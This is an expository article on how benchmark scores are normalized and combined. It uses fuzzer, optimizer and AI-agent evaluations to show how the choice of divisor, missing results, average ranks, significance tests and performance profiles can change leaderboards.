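The divisor came from LibAFL's best trial, which was the best of any fuzzer's, even though LibAFL had the lower median. No fuzzer scores 100% in the last column, because a median is normally below the best trial. The published table rounds both scores down to 90, so it doesn't show AFL++'s small lead.

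The choice of divisor changes how much a task counts in an average over tasks, but not the order of the fuzzers on that task, because every fuzzer's median is divided by the same number. Dividing by the best trial instead of the highest median shrinks every difference between fuzzers by about 9% on freetype2 and by 11% on openthread, where the highest median was 3,587 and the best trial reached 4,037. On openssl, it changes almost nothing because the best trial was only 0.2% above the highest median.

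Missing results had a much larger effect on this report. The experiment was unfinished, and only libFuzzer had results on all 23 tasks. AFL had results on six, and its average normalized score was 21.46, which matches the published medians if each of the other 17 tasks counts as zero. Its average over the six tasks alone is 82.3. Counting missing tasks as zero also widens the gap between the leaders. LibAFL scored 94.75 with one task missing and AFL++ scored 89.38 with two missing, but they average 99.1 and 97.9 over the tasks each of them ran.

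### A maximum grows with the number of trials

The best single trial's score is a poor divisor because it is likely to be higher when the evaluator runs more trials, even if the entrants stay the same.

For normally distributed results, it is possible to calculate how fast the maximum grows. Let φ(x) be the density of the standard normal distribution at x, and Φ(x) the probability of a result below x. Any of the n trials could be the highest. The density for a given trial to end at x is φ(x), and the other n − 1 trials all fall below x with probability Φ(x)^(n−1). The expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean, is therefore

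∫ x · n · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx.

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives a general integral for the expected value of the best, second-best and every lower-ranked result. The integral has no simple solution, but Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates its values. The expected maximum is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean with 20 trials and 2.75 with 200.

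LibAFL's results on freetype2 fit this well. Its 20 trials had a mean of 11,517 and a standard deviation of 650, and the best trial was 1.85 standard deviations above the mean. The next table gives estimates of how the scores would change with a different number of LibAFL trials. The estimates assume normally distributed results and ignore the small chance that another fuzzer would have the best trial.

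| LibAFL's trials | Expected best trial | AFL++'s score | LibAFL's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,272 | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 12,730 | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| 100 | 13,146 | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| 200 | 13,301 | 86.9% | 86.3% |

Both fuzzers' scores fall by about seven points between the first row and the last, although neither fuzzer has become worse. Adding entrants has the same effect as adding trials, since ten similar fuzzers with 20 trials each give 200 chances of an unusually high result. An evaluator therefore can't compare scores from two experiments that had different numbers of trials or entrants. Someone who saw LibAFL fall from 93.5% in a small experiment to 86.3% in a large one might wrongly conclude that a new version was worse.

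The real maximum can't keep growing as it would under a normal distribution, because a program has a finite amount of code. More trials lower the scores on tasks with widely scattered results but hardly affect scores on tasks where every trial gives nearly the same result.

The highest median is a better divisor than the best single trial, because more trials bring each median closer to its true value. It still tends to be slightly too high, since it is the maximum of several uncertain estimates. With ten equally good fuzzers and 20 trials each, the highest median would be about 0.4 standard deviations above the true value on average. With 200 trials each, the excess would fall to about 0.14, while the best single trial would keep rising. Tanabe mentions a similar bias in the *virtual best solver*, an imaginary program that always picks the best optimizer for each function. Its performance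 can look too good when the optimizers are randomized.

Scores based on the highest median are fairly stable when the fuzzers, programs and number of trials stay the same. Metzman and colleagues ran their main experiment twice more, and no fuzzer's average score changed by more than 0.9 points. The winner still changed, with AFL++ beating Honggfuzz by 97.35 to 97.30 in the third run.

Dividing by the best result does not make scores comparable between experiments with different entrants. *FrameShift* (2025), which tests a way for fuzzers to resize inputs without breaking their format, follows FuzzBench in scoring each fuzzer as a percentage of the highest coverage on each program. In its experiment with starting files, LibAFL scored 95.1, which is close to its 94.75 in the May 2024 report only by coincidence. *FrameShift* compared seven fuzzers and variants on 16 programs, with ten trials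 of 48 hours, and the 94.75 includes a zero for a missing task. A stronger rival in either experiment would have lowered LibAFL's score there, and a new entrant can even reverse the order of two others.

### Results that every entrant gets for free

Suppose two fuzzers start from the same inputs, which already give a coverage of 900 on some program. One fuzzer ends at 1,000 and the other at 950. Their normalized scores are 100% and 95%, although the first added 100 and the second only 50. Subtracting the 900 before dividing gives scores of 100% and 50%.

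The more coverage every entrant gets automatically, the closer all the scores are to 100%. Entrants can get some coverage automatically even without starting inputs, because almost any input runs the program's startup code.

Subtracting the starting coverage is right for a user who wants to know how much new code a fuzzer reaches, but it makes the scores less reliable when there is little left to find. If the two fuzzers end at 903 and 901 instead, the scores based on gains are 100% and 33%, even though a difference of two could easily be chance. Without the subtraction, both score about 100%, which fairly reflects how little either fuzzer improved on its starting inputs.

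Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source programs, usually starting from large collections of inputs built up over many years of processor time. Metzman and colleagues tested an extreme case by running their 11 fuzzers from these saturated collections. They compared the results with their main experiment, where each program had only its usual starting files, if any.

| | Main experiment | Saturated starting inputs |
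|---|---|---|
| Worst fuzzer's average normalized score | 85.86% | 97.11% |
| Best average rank | 3.68 | 4.10 |
| Worst average rank | 8.32 | 8.70 |

With saturated inputs, all the average scores fell within less than three points of each other, but the average ranks were about as far apart as before. Ranks don't measure the margin of a win. The fuzzers performed almost identically on most programs, so some of the rank differences are probably due to chance.

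The amount of new code the worst fuzzer found can't be inferred from its score of 97.11%. It found almost nothing new if the collections already covered 97% of what the best fuzzer reached, but nearly as much new code as the best if they covered 50%. According to Metzman and colleagues, most fuzzers made only minimal progress, so the first case is closer to the truth.

The comparison also put AFL, AFL++, libFuzzer and Honggfuzz at a disadvantage. These four had built the collections, so the code they are good at reaching was already covered. Honggfuzz fell from second place by average rank in the main experiment to seventh. The researchers advise against using saturated inputs for a first evaluation, but they consider a good result with such inputs useful because real fuzzing often starts from them.

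They also tried the opposite and removed all the starting files. AFL and four of its relatives then made little progress on six programs, five of which normally come with such files. libFuzzer, which can get past the obstacles in these programs, rose from eighth place to fourth. The part of each result that came from the starting files had partly hidden this difference in ability.

### Other reference points

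Bellemare and colleagues considered several other ways to put scores on a common scale. They compared five learning agents on 55 games, and their results for the shooting game Zaxxon show how much the choice of method matters. The names in the first column are different ways of describing the game to the learning algorithm. The columns after the raw score are calculated from the published averages.

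| Agent | Raw score | Share of best | Min-max score | z-score | Multiple of human score | Multiple of best simple player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSH | 3,365 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 4.1 | about 1,700 |
| BASS | 2,069 | 61% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 2.5 | about 1,000 |
| Basic | 1,392 | 41% | 0.40 | −0.04 | 1.7 | about 700 |
| RAM | 304 | 9% | 0.07 | −0.94 | 0.4 | about 150 |
| DISCO | 70 | 2% | 0.00 | −1.14 | 0.1 | about 35 |

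*Min-max scaling* subtracts the lowest score and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores. A *z-score* subtracts the mean of all the entrants' scores and divides by their standard deviation. The human was a beginner who averaged 820 over five games. The simple players were 37 programs that acted at random or repeated one action, in some cases with occasional random moves. The best of them averaged 2.

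Dividing by such a tiny score makes one game overwhelm the rest. When Bellemare and colleagues averaged scores relative to the simple players over all the games, LSH looked far better than the other agents, entirely because of Zaxxon. They avoided this by using min-max scaling between the lowest and highest scores of the five agents, and called the results *inter-algorithm* scores. These always lie between 0 and 1, so no game can dominate. Their main drawback, which best-observed normalization shares, is that they don't show whether the best agent is any good. In the game Venture, BASS got a perfect 1.0, although none of the agents came close to human performance. The researchers recommended using inter-algorithm scores alongside other measures. With only two entrants, the scores are always 0 and 1 unless there is a tie, so they show who won but not by how much.

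A human reference avoids this drawback but can fail in other ways. In the game Boxing, the human beginner averaged −2 and the random player −1. The usual formula for Atari games sets random play to 0 and human play to 1, so here it divides by −2 − (−1) = −1 and reverses the ranking. The best agent, with 44 points, gets −45, and the worst, with −3, gets 2. Dividing by the best result keeps the order but gives the worst agent −7%, which has no clear meaning. Ratios make sense only when zero means that an entrant achieved nothing. Bellemare and colleagues add that people often play for reasons other than points and bring knowledge that a general learning program doesn't have.

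### Tasks on which everyone is level

Min-max scores and z-scores stretch small differences and shrink large ones. In the May 2024 experiment, AFL++ and AFLFast performed almost equally on openssl, but on libpcap AFLFast was one of the two fuzzers that never got past the first obstacle. The table shows the gap between them on each scale, calculated from the medians of all six fuzzers.

| | openssl | libpcap |
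|---|---|---|
| Median coverage, AFL++ and AFLFast | 5,833 and 5,819.5 | 2,769 and 38.5 |
| Gap as a share of the highest median | 0.2 points | 93.8 points |
| Gap in min-max scores | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gap in z-scores | 2.9 | 2.1 |

AFLFast reached 99.8% of the best coverage on openssl and only 1% on libpcap, yet its min-max score and z-score are worse on openssl. Dividing by the best result keeps the openssl difference small, which is an advantage when entrants differ only by chance. However, it also makes libpcap count about 400 times as much as openssl when comparing these two fuzzers.

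Min-max scaling can also use a fixed value for the worst end of the scale. In *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) combined results from 1,162 training tasks whose losses (errors, where lower is better) differed by orders of magnitude. For each task, they set the loss before training to 1 and the lowest loss that any tested optimizer reached to 0. An optimizer that increased the loss also got 1. This scale gives no credit for performance the model already had before training, and the worst entrant doesn't determine the worst end. The best end still depends on the entrants, but the researchers tested 1,000 settings for each of five families of optimizer, so one more entrant would usually change the best result very little.

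### A fixed baseline

An evaluator can instead compare every entrant with one fixed baseline. *SeedAIchemy* (2025), which uses a language model to collect starting inputs for fuzzers, divides coverage by the final coverage from the inputs that come with the Magma benchmark. *SeedAIchemy* scored above 1, meaning it did better than Magma's inputs, on four of nine programs. These scores don't depend on which other entrants take part, so results from different experiments are comparable as long as the baseline and the conditions stay the same.

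*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) gave seven coding agents a basic training program for each of seven machine-learning tasks and asked them to improve it. Each agent had five runs per task. An agent's overall score is its average percentage improvement over the basic program, so the tasks with the weakest baselines can dominate the score. The last column below uses best-observed normalization instead, calculated from the published means.

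| Agent | Average improvement over baseline | Average share of best result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.2% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 28.7% | 98.4% |

Nearly half of Opus 4.7's total comes from one task, image classification. The baseline program was right only 34.3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 raised this to 69.0%, an improvement of 101%. On a forecasting task with a much stronger baseline, Opus 4.7 improved the result by 2%, although no other agent did better.

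Second and third place swap because the two methods weight the tasks differently. Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT 5.5 on images by 5.1 points when scored against the baseline, but by only 2.5 when scored against the best result. GPT 5.5 won on language modelling, by 4.0 points against the baseline and 6.1 against the best result. Neither order is reliable, because the two systems' accuracies on the image task differ by 1.75 percentage points, while GPT 5.5's own runs had a standard deviation of 5.2.

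The size of an improvement also depends on whether the evaluator counts right or wrong answers. Opus 4.7 raised accuracy by 101% on images and by 16% on sorting news articles by topic. But it reduced errors by 53% on images and by 62% on news, so the improvement is larger on news when the evaluator counts errors.

A baseline needs repeated trials too. Kampa and colleagues ran each basic program only once, so one lucky or unlucky run affects every agent's score on that task.

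### Human contestants as a fixed group

A large group of people can serve as a more detailed reference than a single beginner. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 40 problems from programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. Each contest typically attracts about 1,000 people. Nobody knows the best possible answers to the problems, which include tasks such as planning delivery routes.

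On most problems, a contestant's total is the sum of raw scores over many test cases. On others, the organizers first put the test cases on a common scale. One contest divides each score by the highest score of any participant. Another, where lower is better, divides the lowest score by each participant's score. A third uses ranks. ALE-Bench recalculates these totals with the AI system included, then converts the system's rank among the human contestants into a "performance" value, usually between 0 and 3,500. The average performance over problems was 1,260 for people and 1,520 for the best of four language models that refined their programs for four hours.

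Two AI systems tested years apart can be compared on this scale, because the human results don't change. The scale also reflects how hard it is to gain a place on each problem. A small improvement can move a system up many places where many contestants have nearly equal scores, while a large one may not move it at all where scores are far apart. Systems that beat every contestant can't gain another place, so evaluators have to separate them by their raw scores or rank them against each other.

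## Combining tasks into one score

Once the results on each task are on a common scale, the evaluator has to combine them into one score. The evaluator can average the normalized scores, or ignore the scores and average each entrant's rank on each task. When the results are times, evaluators often draw a curve called a performance profile and measure the area under it. These methods can rank the same entrants differently because they reward different things.

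### Average score and average rank

With N tasks, the *average normalized score* of entrant a is

(1/N) × Σ m(a, t) / max m(b, t),

where the sum runs over the tasks and the maximum over all entrants b. The *average rank* is

(1/N) × Σ rank(a, t),

where the best entrant on a task has rank 1.

Average score depends on how far apart the systems' results are on each task, while average rank depends only on their order. In FuzzBench's May 2024 experiment, AFL++ had the highest median coverage on libjpeg-turbo, 2,551, and LibAFL came fourth with 2,545. LibAFL was three places behind AFL++, but its normalized score was only 0.2 points lower. On mbedtls, LibAFL came first with 3,588.5 and AFL++ came second with 2,789, which put AFL++ one place and 22 points behind.

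An entrant can therefore lead by one measure and trail by the other. FuzzBench's *edges report* compares the fuzzer AFL with a variant by the number of bugs found. The variant leads by average score, 88.09 to 74.36, but AFL leads by average rank, 1.48 to 1.52. With only two fuzzers, ranks this close mean each beat the other about equally often, so the variant's wins must have been much larger than its losses. In FuzzBench's *score report*, which covers AFL and four variants, second and third place also swap between the two measures.

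### Three orders from one experiment

FuzzBench's report on the unfinished May 2024 experiment summarizes the same data in three ways. The third, mean relative coverage, divides each median by the result of the best single trial on the task instead of by the highest median.

| Summary | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average normalized score | LibAFL, 94.75 | libFuzzer, 93.70 | AFL++, 89.38 |
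| Average rank | AFL++, 2.04 | LibAFL, 2.26 | libFuzzer, 2.61 |
| Mean relative coverage | LibAFL, 95.86 | AFL++, 94.62 | libFuzzer, 90.70 |

The first and third orders differ because of missing results, not because the divisor changed. LibAFL has no results on one of the 23 tasks, and AFL++ has none on two. The next table shows both averages recalculated from the results on each task, first counting a missing task as zero and then skipping it.

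| Divisor and treatment of missing tasks | LibAFL | AFL++ | libFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest median, counted as zero | 94.75 | 89.37 | 93.70 |
| Highest median, skipped | 99.05 | 97.89 | 93.70 |
| Best trial, counted as zero | 91.70 | 86.39 | 90.70 |
| Best trial, skipped | 95.86 | 94.62 | 90.70 |

The first row matches the published average scores to within 0.01, and the last row matches the published mean relative coverage exactly. The report therefore seems to count missing tasks as zero in one summary and skip them in the other. With either divisor, libFuzzer ranks second if missing tasks count as zero and third if they are skipped. Each zero lowers a fuzzer's average score by up to 100/23, or about 4.3 points, which is more than the gap between LibAFL and libFuzzer.

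The average ranks fit another rule, which ranks a fuzzer without results just after the last fuzzer that has them. AFL++ ranks fourth on woff2, where three fuzzers have results, and fifth on zlib, where four do. This penalty is mild, but it can rank a fuzzer higher for having no results than for having bad ones. AFL ranks sixth on libpcap after 17 poor trials and fourth on woff2, where it has no trials.

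### What to do about missing results

How to treat a missing result depends on why it's missing. If the fuzzer can't run on the program, a user who wants to test that program gets nothing from it, so a zero or last place is reasonable. If the trials haven't finished, the missing result isn't evidence about the fuzzer, so a zero is wrong. FuzzBench warns beside its diagram that a fuzzer that doesn't support every task can rank lower than it should.

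Skipping missing tasks avoids this penalty but raises the scores of fuzzers whose missing tasks happen to be hard. AFLFast has a higher mean relative coverage than Centipede, 82.33 to 80.58, but on the six tasks where both have results, Centipede did better on five and averaged 94.5 to AFLFast's 78.7. Centipede's overall mean is lower because it includes lcms and proj4, two tasks on which Centipede did very badly and AFLFast has no results. By the median over tasks, given in the same table, AFL comes third with 97.5, ahead of libFuzzer with 95, but five of AFL's six tasks are easy for every fuzzer that ran.

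A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that all the compared entrants have completed. LibAFL, AFL++ and libFuzzer share 20 such tasks, but all six fuzzers share only three, so an evaluator who wants to keep most of the data has to leave out the fuzzers with the fewest completed tasks or compare fuzzers in pairs. The restriction also puts more reliable entrants at a disadvantage when others fail on hard tasks, because each failure removes a task on which the more reliable entrants would have gained.

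It also helps to work out which missing results would change the order. AFL++ would overtake libFuzzer in average normalized score if it reached about 50% of the highest median on each of its two missing tasks. Every fuzzer that ran on those tasks reached at least 92%, so AFL++ would almost certainly have come second in a finished experiment if its other results held. LibAFL is ahead of libFuzzer even with a zero in its average.

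Missing results don't explain the disagreement over first place. The table covers the 20 shared tasks, with ranks among these three fuzzers only.

| | LibAFL | AFL++ | libFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average normalized score | 99.2 | 97.8 | 92.8 |
| Average rank | 1.900 | 1.725 | 2.375 |

AFL++ beats LibAFL on 11 of the 20 tasks and loses on the other nine. About four-fifths of LibAFL's lead in average score comes from mbedtls. LibAFL is the better choice for a user who expects to fuzz programs like mbedtls, but the two are nearly equal on a typical task from this suite.

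### Testing average ranks

Differences in average rank can arise by chance, especially with few tasks. The *Friedman test* checks for this. If k entrants were equally good, every order would be equally likely on each task, and all the average ranks would tend towards (k + 1)/2. The test measures how far they are from that value:

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (R − (k + 1)/2)²,

where R is an entrant's average rank and the sum runs over the entrants. For the three fuzzers on 20 tasks, the first factor is 240/12 = 20. The ranks differ from 2 by −0.1, −0.275 and 0.375, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.226, so χ² is 4.5. Equally good entrants would produce a value at least this large about 10% of the time, so the test finds no significant difference at the usual 5% level.

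When the Friedman test does find a difference, evaluators often use the *Nemenyi test* to see which pairs of entrants differ. Two entrants differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one *critical difference* (CD) apart. *MARS* (2026) gives the formula:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N).

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two average ranks when all entrants are equally good. The factor q rises with the number of entrants because more pairs give more chances of a false alarm. At the 5% level, q is 1.96 for two entrants, 2.34 for three and 2.85 for six. *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?* (2018) compares six procedures on 13 data sets, which gives a CD of 2.09. For six fuzzers on 23 tasks, the CD is 1.57.

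The average ranks of the three leading fuzzers in the May 2024 report differ by only 0.57 at most. With six entrants, a gap of that size would need about 180 tasks to be statistically significant, and the gap of 0.22 between AFL++ and LibAFL would need about 1,200.

### Reading a critical difference diagram

FuzzBench puts a *critical difference diagram* at the top of its reports. According to *The report*, Google's guide to reading them, the diagram places fuzzers along a line by average rank, with the best on the left. Bold bars connect groups of fuzzers that do not differ significantly, and a separate bar shows the length of the critical difference.

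With a CD of 1.57, the published ranks from May 2024 would give three bars. One runs from AFL++ (2.04) to libFuzzer (2.61), one from LibAFL (2.26) to Centipede (3.74), and one from Centipede to AFL and AFLFast (both 4.70). AFL++ and Centipede share no bar, so they differ significantly. LibAFL shares a bar with each of them but can't be equal to both, so a shared bar must mean only that the data don't show a significant difference between two entrants. The right-hand end of this diagram is unreliable because AFL and AFLFast get most of their places from tasks they have no results on.

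In the main experiment of Metzman and colleagues, the top seven of 11 fuzzers by average rank did not differ significantly from one another. AFL++ was significantly better than the last four but not than Honggfuzz, which had a higher average score. When they ran the experiment twice more, Honggfuzz moved from second by average rank to fourth and then third, but the groups of significantly different fuzzers stayed the same, so the groups are a better guide than the exact ranks.

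*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) notes that the Nemenyi test treats marginal and substantial differences the same way. The test also treats every median as equally reliable, although AFL++'s median on libpcap comes from one trial and its median on stb from two. *MARS* adds that the test often misses real differences when there are few tasks, because it applies one strict threshold to all pairs at once.

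Whether two entrants differ significantly can depend on which others are included. In an example from *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015), A and B each win on half the data sets, and a comparison of the two alone gives p = 1. When three more entrants are added, the mean-ranks test shows a significant difference between A and B. This can happen if the others finish between A and B on the tasks that A wins but not on the tasks that B wins. A test that compares only the two entrants avoids this problem. One such test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, also accounts for the size of the differences.

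### Performance profiles

Times need different treatment because some entrants never finish. Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, objected to the usual summaries of solver times because averages let a few very hard problems dominate and need a rule for failures, while ranks don't show the size of the improvement.

Their alternative starts with the *performance ratio*, an entrant's time on a task divided by the fastest entrant's time:

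r(a, t) = m(a, t) / min m(b, t).

This is the same ratio as Tanabe's relative ERT, applied to any time. A failure gets a ratio larger than any success. The *performance profile* of entrant a is the share of tasks on which its ratio is at most τ:

ρ(τ) = (number of tasks with r(a, t) ≤ τ) / N.

The curve starts at τ = 1, where its height is the share of tasks on which the entrant was fastest. It then rises by 1/N for each further task and levels off at the share of tasks the entrant solved. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) considers this combination of speed and success rate the main advantage of performance profiles. They are still among the most widely used tools for comparing optimizers, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026).

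Dolan and Moré tested four solvers on problems such as finding the best way to control a system over time. LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of the problems. LOQO and MINOS each solved about 70% within four times the fastest solver's time. SNOPT was the fastest less often than either, but it solved over 90% when allowed more than 40 times the fastest solver's time. The best solver therefore depends on how long the user is willing to wait.

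With N tasks, a change in one task's results can move a profile by at most 1/N at any point. Dolan and Moré also proved that if none of a solver's ratios changes by more than ε, the area between its old and new profiles is at most ε. Small timing errors therefore change a profile only slightly, although they can swap two ranks.

### From a curve to a score

To rank entrants, an evaluator needs a number instead of a curve. AlgoPerf, the benchmark for neural network training algorithms, uses the area under the profile up to a limit L. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, define the score as

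B = 1/(L − 1) × ∫ ρ(τ) dτ, from τ = 1 to L.

The division makes B equal to 1 for an entrant that is fastest on every task.

This area can also be calculated without drawing the curve. A task with ratio r adds 1/N to the height of the curve from r to L, so it adds (L − r)/N to the area. The score is therefore the average over tasks of a credit,

(L − r)/(L − 1),

with zero for a failure or a ratio above L. AlgoPerf sets L to 4, so the credit is (4 − r)/3. The area under a profile turns out to be another kind of average normalized score. The table compares its credit with best-observed normalization.

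| Time ÷ fastest time | Credit under the profile | Fastest time ÷ time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Failed | 0.00 | 0.00 |

By comparison, AlgoPerf's score gives more credit to an entrant that takes less than three times as long as the fastest, and less credit to one that takes longer. An entrant that takes four times as long gets no more credit than one that never succeeds. Dahl and colleagues call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary, but argue that users would probably prefer a specialized algorithm if it were four times faster on their problem.

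### AlgoPerf's first competition

The first AlgoPerf competition had eight scored tasks and two sets of rules. Under the main rules, each entrant provided a list or range of settings to try. A *study* consisted of five runs with different settings, and only the fastest run counted. The organizers ran five studies per task and took the median of their times. A study that did not reach the target within the time budget was assigned an infinite time, so an entrant had a finite median on a task only if at least three of its five studies reached the target.

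Dahl and colleagues compare the five studies to five people each tuning the algorithm independently, so that the median represents what an average user can expect. An entrant with a 40% chance of reaching the target in each study still has a 32% chance of a finite median time.

Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) analyzed the results in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*. The Distributed Shampoo algorithm won with a score of 0.78, ahead of Schedule-Free AdamW with 0.71. The next table shows Shampoo's score recalculated from the published times.

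| Task | Time ÷ fastest time | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on advertisements | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Image classification, ViT network | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Speech recognition, DeepSpeech network | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| Speech recognition, Conformer network | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Reconstructing medical scans | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| Translation | 2.42 | 0.53 |
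| Image classification, ResNet network | missed target | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.78 |

Shampoo was fastest on only two of the eight tasks. It won because it reached seven targets and was usually close to the fastest entrant.

ResNet shows how much a single task can matter. Only Generalized Adam reached the target in at least three studies, and it needed 97% of the time budget. It still received full credit because no other entrant had a finite time, and this added 0.125 to its total score. It came third with 0.64, but would have been sixth without this task. Shampoo, the baseline and one other entrant each reached the target in at least one study but got the same zero as entrants that never did. Kasimbeg and colleagues see this as a reason to use the median, because it keeps a lucky run from counting as reliable success. But under the same rule, a third successful study can add up to 0.125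 to an entrant's score, more than the gap between first and second place.

They also removed each task in turn. Shampoo stayed first unless they removed the molecule task, in which case Schedule-Free AdamW led by 0.81 to 0.77.

### A fast entrant that often failed

CASPR Adaptive came eighth on this leaderboard with 0.47, because it had finite times on only four of the eight tasks. It did very well on those four, with the fastest time on the molecule task and a tie for fastest on medical scans. When Kasimbeg and colleagues instead ranked the entrants by average speed-up over the baseline, it came third with 24%, compared with 28% for Shampoo.

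The two measures treat failures differently. The speed-up, which uses a geometric mean, counts a failed entrant as having used the whole time budget. On the advertising task, CASPR Adaptive stopped with an error before its first evaluation, but the baseline had needed 94% of the budget, so the failure counted as only 6% slower. On the Conformer task, where the baseline had needed 90%, missing the target counted as 11% slower. On the molecule task, CASPR Adaptive took about 29% of the baseline's time, which is enough to outweigh several such penalties.

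The fourth missing time was on translation. CASPR Adaptive reached that target but failed on a modified version of the task, so the competition's rules cancelled its result on the original. The speed-up calculation ignored this rule. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that average speed-up is easier to understand but penalizes missed targets too weakly. For someone who needs a trained network by a deadline, the leaderboard's eighth place is the better guide. For someone who trains only networks like those on the molecule task, that task's times are more useful than either average.

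### The 2026 leaderboard

The competition's second set of rules required each entrant to work without outside tuning. MLCommons, the consortium that runs AlgoPerf, published a separate leaderboard for these entrants, and a version of Schedule-Free AdamW won with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the baseline. Scores from the two leaderboards aren't comparable, because each score is based on times relative to the fastest entrant under the same rules.

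The 2026 results from Kasimbeg and colleagues use the second set of rules and faster hardware. Because none of the 13 entrants reached the ResNet target, the highest possible score on the nine tasks was 8/9, or 0.89. The table shows the top six. The last column gives the scores recalculated from the published times with a limit of 2 instead of 4, so an entrant gets no credit on a task if it takes more than twice as long as the fastest.

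| Entrant | Targets reached | Tasks on which fastest | Score, limit 4 | Score, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 6 | 2 | 0.568 | 0.53 |
| AdEMAMix, AdamW equivalent (PyTorch) | 6 | 1 | 0.519 | 0.38 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW (PyTorch) | 5 | 1 | 0.467 | 0.29 |
| NAdamW baseline (JAX) | 5 | 0 | 0.451 | 0.26 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 0 | 0.441 | 0.31 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 4 | 2 | 0.423 | 0.38 |

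The winner reached as many targets as any other entrant and was fastest on two tasks. Its score of 0.568 is far below 0.85, but the tasks, hardware and rivals all changed, so the lower score doesn't show that training algorithms have become worse.

Muon was also the fastest on two tasks but reached only four targets. It comes sixth with a limit of 4 but ties with AdEMAMix for second place with a limit of 2. A low limit favours speed because the score approaches the share of tasks on which the entrant was fastest as the limit approaches 1. As the limit becomes very large, the score approaches the share of targets reached, which favours reliability. Most entrants in the first competition kept their places when Kasimbeg and colleagues varied the limit, but Muon's change in rank shows that this isn't true of every set of entrants.

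## How adding an entrant can reverse two others

Someone choosing between entrants A and B would expect their order to depend only on A's and B's results, and so to stay the same when a third entrant, C, is added. In voting theory, this property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Average normalized scores, average ranks and performance profiles all lack it because they score each entrant against the others.

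The problem is well known in other fields. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) traces a 40-year debate in decision analysis to a 1983 paper by Belton and Gear. They showed that adding an option could reverse the order of two others in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for weighing options by several criteria.

### A newcomer that sets a new best

In this invented example, higher is better and each result is divided by the best on its task.

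| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 100 | 80 | 5 |
| Task 2 | 60 | 90 | 300 |
| Average normalized score without C | 0.83 | 0.90 | |
| Average normalized score with C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.525 |

Adding C moves A from second place to first, although C comes last. Without C, B's advantage of 30 on task 2 becomes a score difference of 30/90, or 0.33, which is larger than A's advantage of 0.20 on task 1. C raises the divisor on task 2 to 300, so the same 30 becomes only 0.10.

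In general, A's lead over B is the average over tasks of

(m(A, t) − m(B, t)) / M(t),

where M(t) is the best result on task t. A newcomer can change this lead only by setting a new best on some task, which makes that task count for less. In the example, any C that scores above 150 on task 2 without beating 100 on task 1 puts A ahead. If A is at least as good as B on every task, no newcomer can put B ahead, because none of the terms can become negative.

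### A newcomer that finishes between two others

With average ranks, a new entrant can reverse the order of two others without winning any task. Suppose the order is A, B, C on three tasks and B, C, A on two. When only A and B are ranked, A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Adding C moves A's average to 1.8 and leaves B's at 1.6, so B now leads A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank without C | 1.4 | 1.6 | |
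| Average rank with C | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Adding C moves B ahead of A into first place, even though C loses to B on every task. C beats A on two tasks, so A drops one place on each, while B's rank on every task stays the same.

In *Absolute Ranking*, Jing and Liu (2024) constructed a larger example with 500 optimization problems, where lower scores are better. On 100 problems, optimizer A scores 1 and optimizer B scores 99. On the other 400, A scores 99 and B scores 98. When the only other entrant is a weaker optimizer, B has the better average rank, 1.2 to A's 1.8. Then 97 more optimizers join that finish between A and B on the first 100 problems and ahead of both on the rest. A now has the better average rank, 79.4 to B's 98.2. Both differences are statistically significant at the 0.1% level.

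Jing and Liu got the same reversal from the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each entrant from all the pairwise results. When the extra optimizers are added, its estimate of the chance that A beats B rises from 20% to 99.92%, although A still beats B on only 100 of the 500 problems. They consider the larger field's ranking more plausible, because A is far better on some problems and only slightly worse on the others. The extra optimizers fill the gap between 1 and 99, so the ranks reflect how large that gap is.

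Near-copies of one entrant can also distort average ranks. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* describes a researcher who enters a new algorithm along with several weaker variants of it. The new algorithm finishes one place behind its rival on tasks the rival wins, but several places ahead on tasks it wins itself, because its variants also beat the rival there. With four variants, the new algorithm has the better average rank, 1.8 to 2.0, even if it beats the rival on only two tasks out of ten. Without the variants, the rival has the better average rank, 1.2 to 1.8.

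Fields like this are common. Four of the 13 entries in the 2026 AlgoPerf results of Kasimbeg and colleagues were versions of Schedule-Free AdamW. AlgoPerf does not use average ranks, so one of these versions can affect the other entrants' scores only when it is the fastest on a task.

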